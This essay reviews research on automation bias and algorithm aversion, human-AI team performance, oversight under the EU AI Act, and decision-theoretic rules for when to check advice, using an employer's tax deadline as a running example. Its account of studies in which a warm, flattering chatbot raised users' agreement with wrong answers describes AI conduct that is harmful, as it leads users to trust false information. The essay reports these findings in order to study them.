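Courts in the Horizon cases trusted a computer too much, but people can also trust one too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. An employer with this bias would delay filing because the assistant gave a later date, without opening the notice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Either mistake can look like ordinary judgment at the time, so experimenters usually detect them by controlling when the advice is right.

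### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

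| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion and about 18% of those with a correct one. If these rates held across all 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion.

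The study didn't compare the results with unaided reading, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so it can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong by themselves. The researchers also chose the 30% error rate, and *Augmentation or erosion* warns against applying the figures directly to clinics.

A smaller study fills the first gap. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had 10 breast screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The typical reader caught 71% of those cancers without the tool but only 39% with it. The tool also raised false alarms on 14 healthy cases, yet the readers correctly cleared more of these with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). They were evidently not just copying it, and they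 seem to have been reassured by an unmarked image more than they were alarmed by a marked one.

Every reader did the unaided round first, so practice or memory could have affected the second round. The test set also contained far more of the tool's mistakes than a clinic would see, so the result is compatible with MASAI, where AI support raised the number of cancers found. The extra prompts also slowed reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that cases with four or more prompts took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 for cases with none.

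False alarms from AI can mislead less experienced readers of medical scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI falsely marked one, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. The rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

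### Rejecting good advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Research on algorithm aversion often starts from this finding, which *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. Relying less on the algorithm can be unreasonable if it still makes fewer mistakes than they do.

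*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would follow an accurate lie-detection model. Each of 373 participants read ten personal accounts, such as a description of a car accident, along with the model's prediction of whether the writer was lying. Half the accounts were false. The researchers told some participants that the model was 89% accurate and others 54%, and made its predictions match those figures.

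Participants followed the accurate model more closely, as they should. But they departed further from the model's high-confidence predictions, especially when it predicted a lie. This may be partly because people avoid the ends of a scale, which puts their answers further from extreme predictions than from mild ones, but that doesn't explain the difference between lies and truths. Overall, letting people adjust the predictions either didn't help or made the results worse. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model was right 69% of the time by itself, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its predictions.

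The experiment does not show that people rejected the advice because it came from a machine, since no participants received the same predictions from a human expert. They may have rejected it because many overestimated their own ability to spot lies, or because accusing someone of lying is unpleasant whoever suggests it. People also lose trust in human advisers after an error. In Kim, Daneshi and colleagues' own experiment, 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser. They trusted the adviser less after an error, even though the final schedule was always correct. When an AI assistant corrected the error, they did not trust the assistant more.

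### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in units of g, where 1 means a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. In October 2026, the same team published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI.

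| People with AI, compared with | 2020–2023 experiments | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore usually helped people, but on average they would have done better still by leaving the task to whichever of the two was better alone. In the first analysis, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

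One research team found both patterns using the same experimental design and equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on an AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

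The comparison with the better of the two is demanding because a user often doesn't know in advance which is better, and a higher score picked afterward is partly luck. In the newer analysis, only 171 of 1,955 measurements included the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, with small human audits. But two analyses of almost entirely different studies found the same pattern.

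Trials with doctors show that results can vary by task. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that gave 50 physicians diagnostic cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory. It also describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients' care. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

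Some teams of people and AI do outperform the AI alone, even when the AI is better than the people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people alone answered just over a third of quiz questions correctly and the best AI on each team answered about three-quarters, but the teams answered 81.7%. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked the requirements for ruling against someone who had not responded to a lawsuit. They did worse alone than the AI on every requirement, but with its help they generally outperformed it, and they caught most of its mistakes. They may have had an advantage over people judging hotel reviews because legal requirements gave them something definite to look for.

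### When a checker lowers accuracy

A person who can overrule an accurate system can make its results worse. Checking helps only if it corrects more wrong answers than it wrongly overrules right ones. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and a checker corrects 60% of its errors but wrongly overrules 10% of its correct answers. The corrections raise accuracy by 3 percentage points, but the wrongly overruled answers lower it by 9.5, leaving it at 88.5%. To break even, the checker could wrongly overrule no more than about 3% of the correct answers. A checker who remembers the errors they caught could easily believe they were helping.

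In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to the working-paper version. A ban on all overrides would have prevented those judges from improving on the algorithm's decisions.

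A checker who rarely overrules the machine may add little. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where human help should be most valuable. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their acceptance was therefore very weak evidence that the answer was correct, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

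Lower accuracy can be worth accepting when one kind of mistake costs much more than the other. Suppose an assistant tells 1,000 employers that their deadline has moved, and is right for 950 of them. The same checker would save 30 of the other 50 from a penalty of 5,000 each, or 150,000 in total, but would make 95 of the 950 file a month earlier than necessary. The number of employers with the wrong date would rise from 50 to 115, while the number penalized would fall from 50 to 20.

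### What makes people check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened a website that wasn't an AI tool for all six questions, while 63 never did. People who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check. Participants were not detectably more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, so they were not focusing their effort on the answers that needed it.

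Half the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same answers but added emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" These participants had about twice the estimated odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The estimated increase for right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong, which is harmful only when it is wrong. Warmth did not measurably change how often participants checked the answers.

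Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, which Yazan and colleagues take as support for checking one AI against another. But individual participants did no better on questions where they consulted more AI tools than they usually did, so people who use several tools may just be better at answering such questions. The sample was also unusual, because most people who started the study left when they learned that they had to install an extension.

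*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels help people judge an answer. The researchers showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots included sources or a confidence rating, and the rating was varied independently of whether the answer was right.

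Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average on a five-point scale and incorrect answers at 3.63, even though the incorrect drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Among those who saw a confidence rating, answers labelled high confidence averaged 3.77 and those labelled low confidence averaged 3.62. The label carried no information about the answer, yet it affected opinions about as much as the answer's correctness did. The differences between types of label disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Each participant saw only one screenshot, and the study measured opinions, not whether people would have looked anything up. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, almost 95% said they verified answers at least sometimes, but records show that people rarely open citations.

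*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment that tested ways for people to check a chatbot's answers within the chatbot itself. Each of the 477 participants asked an AI health assistant a question and received a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants found the more conversational version more credible. The researchers also compared four designs: a small warning icon, a button users had to click to continue, a button they could choose to click, and no check.

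The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer, as nearly half of those with the option did. People who choose to check may be more skeptical to begin with, so the button may not explain the whole drop. The chatbot was also wrong every time, so a tool that made people distrust every answer would have done equally well in this experiment. Only a test that included correct answers could show whether the button helps people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

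### An AI second opinion and a doctor's credibility

A second opinion from AI can also change how people see the first adviser. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes another Penn State experiment, in which 135 adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended a common form of talking therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed.

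Agreement made the recommendation seem more credible. Disagreement made the medical question seem more uncertain and the doctor seem lazier. Both effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex humanlike. The experiment measured impressions, not whether either opinion was right, so it doesn't show whether doctors who consult AI give better or worse advice. It does suggest an adviser could lose standing by revealing a disagreement. One of the researchers proposes that doctors mention it indirectly, by saying that a tool has highlighted some points to explore. That might protect the doctor's credibility, but a patient who doesn't realize the two opinions conflict has less reason to investigate.

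### Remedies and their costs

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately, so the AI's advice can't influence the person's first judgment. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers calculated how the procedure would have performed on more than 41,000 existing judgments from 10 datasets, on subjects including skin cancer and fake videos. It did better in all 10 datasets than the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The overall improvement was 4.45 percentage points.

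The gain came from the roughly 34 in every 100 cases where the AI disagreed with the first person. The AI was right in about 21 of these and wrong in about 13. People who saw the advice switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, but correctly kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. They therefore ended up right in about 17 or 18 of the 34 cases. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of the cases where it was wrong, and so was right in 21 of the 34.

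Following the AI in every disagreement would also have given about 21. On these averages, the procedure mainly stops people from rejecting good advice and is not a strong defense against bad advice. When the AI was wrong, the procedure gave the right answer about 12 percentage points less often than people who saw the advice did. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Answering first has a drawback even without a second person, because people tend to stick with an answer they have already given. An employer who writes down January 31 and then sees the assistant's later date should reread the notice before settling on either date.

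Prompts to pause take less effort, but a prompt that people can ignore may achieve little, as with the warning icon in the Penn State experiment. A required click takes only a few seconds, though people who face one on every answer may learn to click without reading. It is probably better to interrupt them only when the stakes are high or the answer is unusual.

Seeded errors are mistakes that an organization plants to see whether its checkers catch them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training with known wrong cases and auditing a sample of the cases in which people agreed with the machine. Dratsch and colleagues did the reverse, starting radiologists on ten correct suggestions. It is uncertain how much seeded errors improve checking, but they are clearly useful for measuring it. A mixture of planted right and wrong answers shows how many errors a checker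 corrects and how many correct answers they spoil. An organization needs both figures to decide whether that person should be able to overrule the system. Seeding errors takes up checkers' time, and someone may act on a planted error before anyone removes it.

Feedback on past decisions could help people learn when to rely on a system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most experiments never told participants how their decisions had turned out. Those that did had somewhat better results from combining people and AI. The evidence is tentative, since the studies also differed in other ways. Outside experiments, feedback is often incomplete. A judge who keeps someone in jail never learns whether that person would have returned to court. An employer who ignores the assistant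 and files early may never find out that the later date was right, whereas one who files too late will learn of the mistake from the penalty.

### The EU's human oversight rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing loan eligibility. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, it requires overseers to remember that people can slip into "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

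Awareness and the power to overrule don't guarantee better decisions, as the bail judges show. Another part of the Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Planted cases would be one way to test that competence. Article 14 also generally requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people from a distance, such as by their faces.

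When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The 2024 text may therefore be out of date on this point, and the date now in force can be found in the latest amended text. An ordinary chatbot answering a question about a tax deadline would not normally count as high-risk, so the employer would have to arrange their own oversight whichever date applies.

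## Deciding how much to check and when to stop

An employer who has to arrange their own oversight could read the notice, call an accountant, phone the tax authority and then look for ways to check all three. At some point, the next step takes more time or money than it is likely to save.

### The value of a check

A simple formula gives the average benefit of checking advice that a person would otherwise follow:

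value of a check = chance the advice is wrong × share of errors the check catches × loss avoided − cost of false alarms − cost of the check

Suppose the assistant's later date has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case waiting would cost 5,000. Reading the official notice catches 90% of wrong dates, so it saves 0.1 × 0.9 × 5,000 = 450 on average.

The employer might also misread the notice and reject 5% of correct dates. They would then prepare the filing a month earlier than necessary and spend 1,000 on overtime. This would happen 4.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.05), costing 45 on average. If the ten minutes of reading are worth 10, the check is worth 450 − 45 − 10 = 395.

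Out of 1,000 such answers, 855 of the 900 correct dates and 10 of the 100 wrong ones would pass the check. A date that passes therefore has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong (10 / 865).

An accountant who charges 100, catches 90% of the remaining errors and raises no false alarms would save the employer only about 52 more, which is less than the fee, so the employer should stop checking. If the penalty were 50,000, the accountant would save about 520, and the employer should hire them. The fee is worth paying once the penalty exceeds about 9,600.

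*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of AI agents. It recommends stronger checking when the extra cost is no more than the loss from the extra errors the checking would catch. The model also distinguishes between errors a step inherits and errors it adds. For example, even a perfect check of the date won't prevent an employer from then writing the wrong day in the calendar.

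### The value of information

The formula is a special case of what decision theorists call the value of information. Torsell (2024) traces the idea's history in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less can be equally correct relative to that evidence. I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof that people who choose whatever has the best average outcome can never expect free evidence to make them worse off. They can expect it to help unless the same action would be best whatever they found. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage had proved the theorem independently in 1954.

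The proof compares two ways of choosing. Someone who doesn't look has to pick one action for every possible result. Someone who looks can pick the best action for each result, and is still free to pick the same one every time. If f(j, k) is what action j contributes to the average outcome when the evidence turns out to be k, then

sum over k of [max over j of f(j, k)] ≥ max over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)]

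The table applies this to the filing case, where p is the chance that the assistant's date is wrong.

| Choice | Average cost | Cost when p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait without checking | 5,000p | 500 |
| Read the notice, then decide | 60 + 450p | 105 |
| File by January 31 without checking | 1,000(1 − p) | 900 |

Reading the notice beats waiting by 395, as before, but a check should always be compared with the best choice available without it. If filing early cost only 100, an employer who filed by January 31 without checking would lose 90 on average, and reading the notice would improve on that by only about 25. High stakes are a reason to check only when there is no inexpensive way to be safe. If the penalty were 50,000 and filing early still cost 100, reading the notice would be worth nothing, because filing early would be the better choice even if the notice seemed to confirm the later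 date.

In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used the same reasoning to help doctors decide when to order a test. They derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. With the original costs in the table, the employer should follow the assistant without checking if p is below about 1.3%, file by January 31 without checking if p is above about 65%, and read the notice otherwise.

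AI systems can use thresholds to decide when to run an expensive check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a cheap checker's scores are calibrated, an optimal policy is to accept answers with high scores, reject those with low scores and send the rest to a stronger checker. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) extends the problem to several checkers with different prices, since the cheapest one doesn't suit every question.

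### Shared errors, guessed rates and irreversible harm

The accountant's 90% catch rate may not apply to errors the employer missed when reading the notice, because an accountant who reads the same notice may miss them too. If each of them misses 10% of errors and r is their error correlation, the accountant catches only 90% × (1 − r) of the errors the employer missed. With a penalty of 50,000, the saving from the call falls from 520 when r is 0 to 260 when r is 0.5, and drops below the accountant's fee when r is above about 0.8. The employer would then do better to pay for a check that uses different evidence.

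The 10% error rate may be only a guess, but reading the notice is the best choice at any rate between 1.3% and 65%. The decision to call the accountant depends more on the rate. With a 5,000 penalty, the call is worth its cost if the assistant's starting error rate is above about 18%. An assistant that gets half of all recent rule changes wrong would be well above that. Its date would still have a 9.5% chance of being wrong after passing the first check, and the call would save about 430.

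An organization that regularly uses an assistant can measure how often its answers are wrong by running a pilot in which people verify them, as *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) suggests. Kiyani and colleagues note that a firm that never checks the answers it accepts gets no sign that too many are wrong. Their method keeps measuring by sending the stronger checker a small random share of the answers it would otherwise have accepted or rejected.

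Irreversible harm is harder to put into the formula. In an average, a loss of 50,000 counts ten times as much as a loss of 5,000, but the larger loss might close the business. Economists often allow for this by assuming that the value of money rises with the logarithm of the amount, so each further loss hurts more than the last. For a firm with 60,000 in total, the call to the accountant would then be worth about 1,100 instead of 520. This kind of adjustment is inadequate for a harm like a fatal drug dose, where a second check can be sensible even if an error is very unlikely.

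However, irreversible steps do not always need the strongest check. Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on small Sudoku puzzles, in which one wrong digit often makes the puzzle impossible to finish. An AI system solved 44.2% of the puzzles when a strong checker examined every step, and 33.6% with a weaker checker alone. Their method, which used the strong checker selectively, solved 43.1% with 46% fewer strong checks. A slightly lower success rate is easier to accept in a puzzle than in a hospital, though. The method also worked less well on the hardest mathematics problems they tried, where the weaker checker was less decisive.

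### When checks conflict

Suppose the employer reads the notice and concludes that the extension doesn't cover their district, but the accountant says it does. The employer can ask the accountant which sentence settles the matter and find where their reasoning differs, instead of deciding whom to believe. If the accountant points to the first paragraph, they have probably overlooked the fourth. If they point to a later notice that added more districts, the employer was working from old information.

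If the employer can't find that step, they can weigh the two sources by their track records. Under the earlier assumptions, the employer rejects 90 wrong dates for every 45 correct ones, so a rejected date is twice as likely to be wrong as right. The accountant approves every correct date and 10% of wrong ones. If the two sources are independent, the accountant's approval multiplies the odds that the date is right by 10, which makes them 5 to 1 in favor of the later date.

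Yet at these odds, waiting is no better for the employer than filing early. Waiting carries a one-in-six chance of a 5,000 penalty, so it costs about 833 on average. Filing early has a five-in-six chance of wasting 1,000, so it also costs about 833 on average. With a higher penalty, filing early would be better, even though the later date is probably right.

Delay is another option if it does no harm. On January 10, the employer can wait a few days for the tax authority to call back. By January 31, not deciding is in effect a decision to wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of a doctor whose colleagues are evenly split between surgery and medication. She can suspend judgment about which is better, but as long as she keeps investigating, she has in effect chosen not to operate. The employer can likewise stay undecided about the true deadline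 and still file by January 31, because that choice is easier to recover from.

### What philosophers say about disagreement

Philosophers have debated how much a disagreement should change someone's mind, usually when the two sides are "epistemic peers", meaning roughly that they are equally well placed to get the answer right. Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence*, gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and have been right equally often when they disagreed before. One calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each friend should become about as confident in the other's figure as in their own.

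This "conciliatory" position often rests on a principle called Independence. Under this principle, people deciding how much weight to give someone who disagrees should set aside the reasoning behind their own answer. Otherwise the first friend could argue that the share is $43, so the other friend, who said $45, must be wrong. An employer would make the same mistake by rejecting the accountant's date simply because it differed from their own.

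"Steadfast" philosophers hold that people may often keep their original view. Some argue that everyone has to rely on their own faculties, even to judge a disagreement. Others point to cases such as a second version of the restaurant example. One friend works out the bill on paper, repeats it by another method and confirms it several times with a calculator. The other, who has also been writing and using a calculator, still says $45. Many people think the first friend should hardly change their answer.

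Christensen replies that this verdict may be compatible with Independence. Two people who had really checked so carefully would almost never get different answers, so when their answers differ, one of them is probably confused, joking or lying. Each can rule this out more easily for themselves than for the other. The reply is even stronger for a chatbot, because an employer who has read the notice three times knows that they have, but has only the assistant's word that it did the same.

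Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the view that people should always give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. He agrees that if two equally reliable thermometers show different temperatures and there is no other evidence, neither reading deserves more confidence. But people who disagree often have evidence they can re-examine. In one of his cases, the evidence supports only 30% confidence in a claim, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for them to split the difference at 80%, and that they should believe what all their evidence supports, including the evidence they misread.

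Christensen accepts that the resulting belief may be unreasonable, but attributes this to the original misreading. He holds that compromise can be the right response to the disagreement even if it doesn't correct earlier mistakes.

The dispute matters less for the employer than it might seem. If two chatbots of similar reliability give dates without support, they are much like Kelly's thermometers, and the employer has no reason to favor the one consulted first. Once the employer opens the notice, both philosophers allow its wording to count as evidence, and neither would recommend averaging two misreadings of it.

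Giving two opinions equal weight is also different from averaging their levels of confidence. Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% confident in a dose and asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently reaches 96% confidence in the same dose. The first doctor should become more confident, whereas averaging would make the doctor less confident.

The employer will rarely know whether an assistant or an accountant is a peer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the right response is probably the same as it would be for a known peer when there is no good reason to think either side is better placed. If there is one, such as a record of correct answers on recent deadlines, the employer should give the better source more weight.

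### Does every check need another check?

A skeptic could object that no amount of checking is enough. The notice supports the date only if the employer has read it properly, that reading needs its own support, and so on. This problem, known to philosophers since antiquity, is called Agrippa's trilemma. A chain of reasons must either go on forever, run in a circle or stop at something without support.

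One reason to stop checking is that each later check has less left to save. In the filing case, following the assistant without checking costs 500 on average, so all the checks together can save at most 500. Reading the notice saves 450 of that before costs. If the date passes that check, asking the accountant saves about 52, and an equally good third check would save about 5. The employer may stop when the next check would cost more than it saves, without having to rule out all doubt.

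This answer assumes that the employer's estimates are roughly right, and the skeptic can ask what supports them. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) offers a more general reply. When each reason only makes the next claim more probable, distant reasons matter less than nearby ones. Suppose the date is 95% likely to be right if the employer's reading is sound and 50% likely if it isn't. Suppose the same two figures connect the reading to whatever supports it, and so on down the chain.

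| Reasons considered | Lowest possible probability that the date is right | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 90.2% | 91.0% |

After six reasons, the rest of the chain could change the answer by less than one percentage point. In the chapter *Finite Minds*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe justification as a trade-off between accuracy and the number of reasons a person can handle. They sympathize with Peter Klein, who holds that context determines how far someone must trace their reasons.

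The range narrows slowly when each claim depends almost entirely on the next, as when a date would be right 99% of the time if a notice were genuine but only 1% of the time if it were forged. The argument assumes that the figures linking the reasons are correct. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say these figures come from experiments, but the employer's are mostly estimates. The argument therefore shows that an endless chain need not prevent justified belief, but not that any particular chain is sound.

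The employer can stop checking once they have confirmed that the tax authority's notice is genuine, current and applicable to their office, because the authority sets the deadline and no other source is better placed to confirm it. It may also be reasonable to stop when no likely result would change what the employer does, or when the remaining checks share the weaknesses of those already done.

### Who bears the cost

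Checking is most worthwhile for people who already know what to look for. Suppose half an hour of an employee's time costs 30, and a skilled employee catches 60% of the remaining errors in each half hour. If there is a 10% chance of an error that carries a 5,000 penalty, successive half hours save 300, 120, 48 and 19 on average, so it is worth checking for an hour and a half. An employee who has never read a tax notice might catch only 5% of errors in the first half hour. That would save 25, less than the 30 it costs, so a rational person would not start.

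*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how workers choose whether to give a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result. In the model, a small difference in checking skill can determine whether a worker checks the result or accepts everything. A more accurate AI can make some workers' results worse from the organization's point of view, because they stop doing the task themselves or check less. These effects can arise without automation bias, since the workers are choosing what is best for themselves.

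A skilled employee's interests may differ from their employer's. If a late filing costs the firm 5,000 but costs the employee only 400, perhaps through a smaller bonus, the first half hour of checking saves the employee 24 and costs them 30, so they would skip a check that is worth 300 to the firm. The firm could correct this by paying for the time and treating the check as part of the job.

People who use a chatbot on their own are not paid for the time they spend checking, and they bear the whole loss if the advice is wrong. Those with the least time or skill can often protect themselves only by choosing the safer action, such as filing by the usual date, which also has drawbacks. Others could check for them far more cheaply. If 10,000 employers each spend 10 on reading the flood notice, they spend 100,000 to answer a question that the tax authority could settle with a web page listing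 the deadline for each address.
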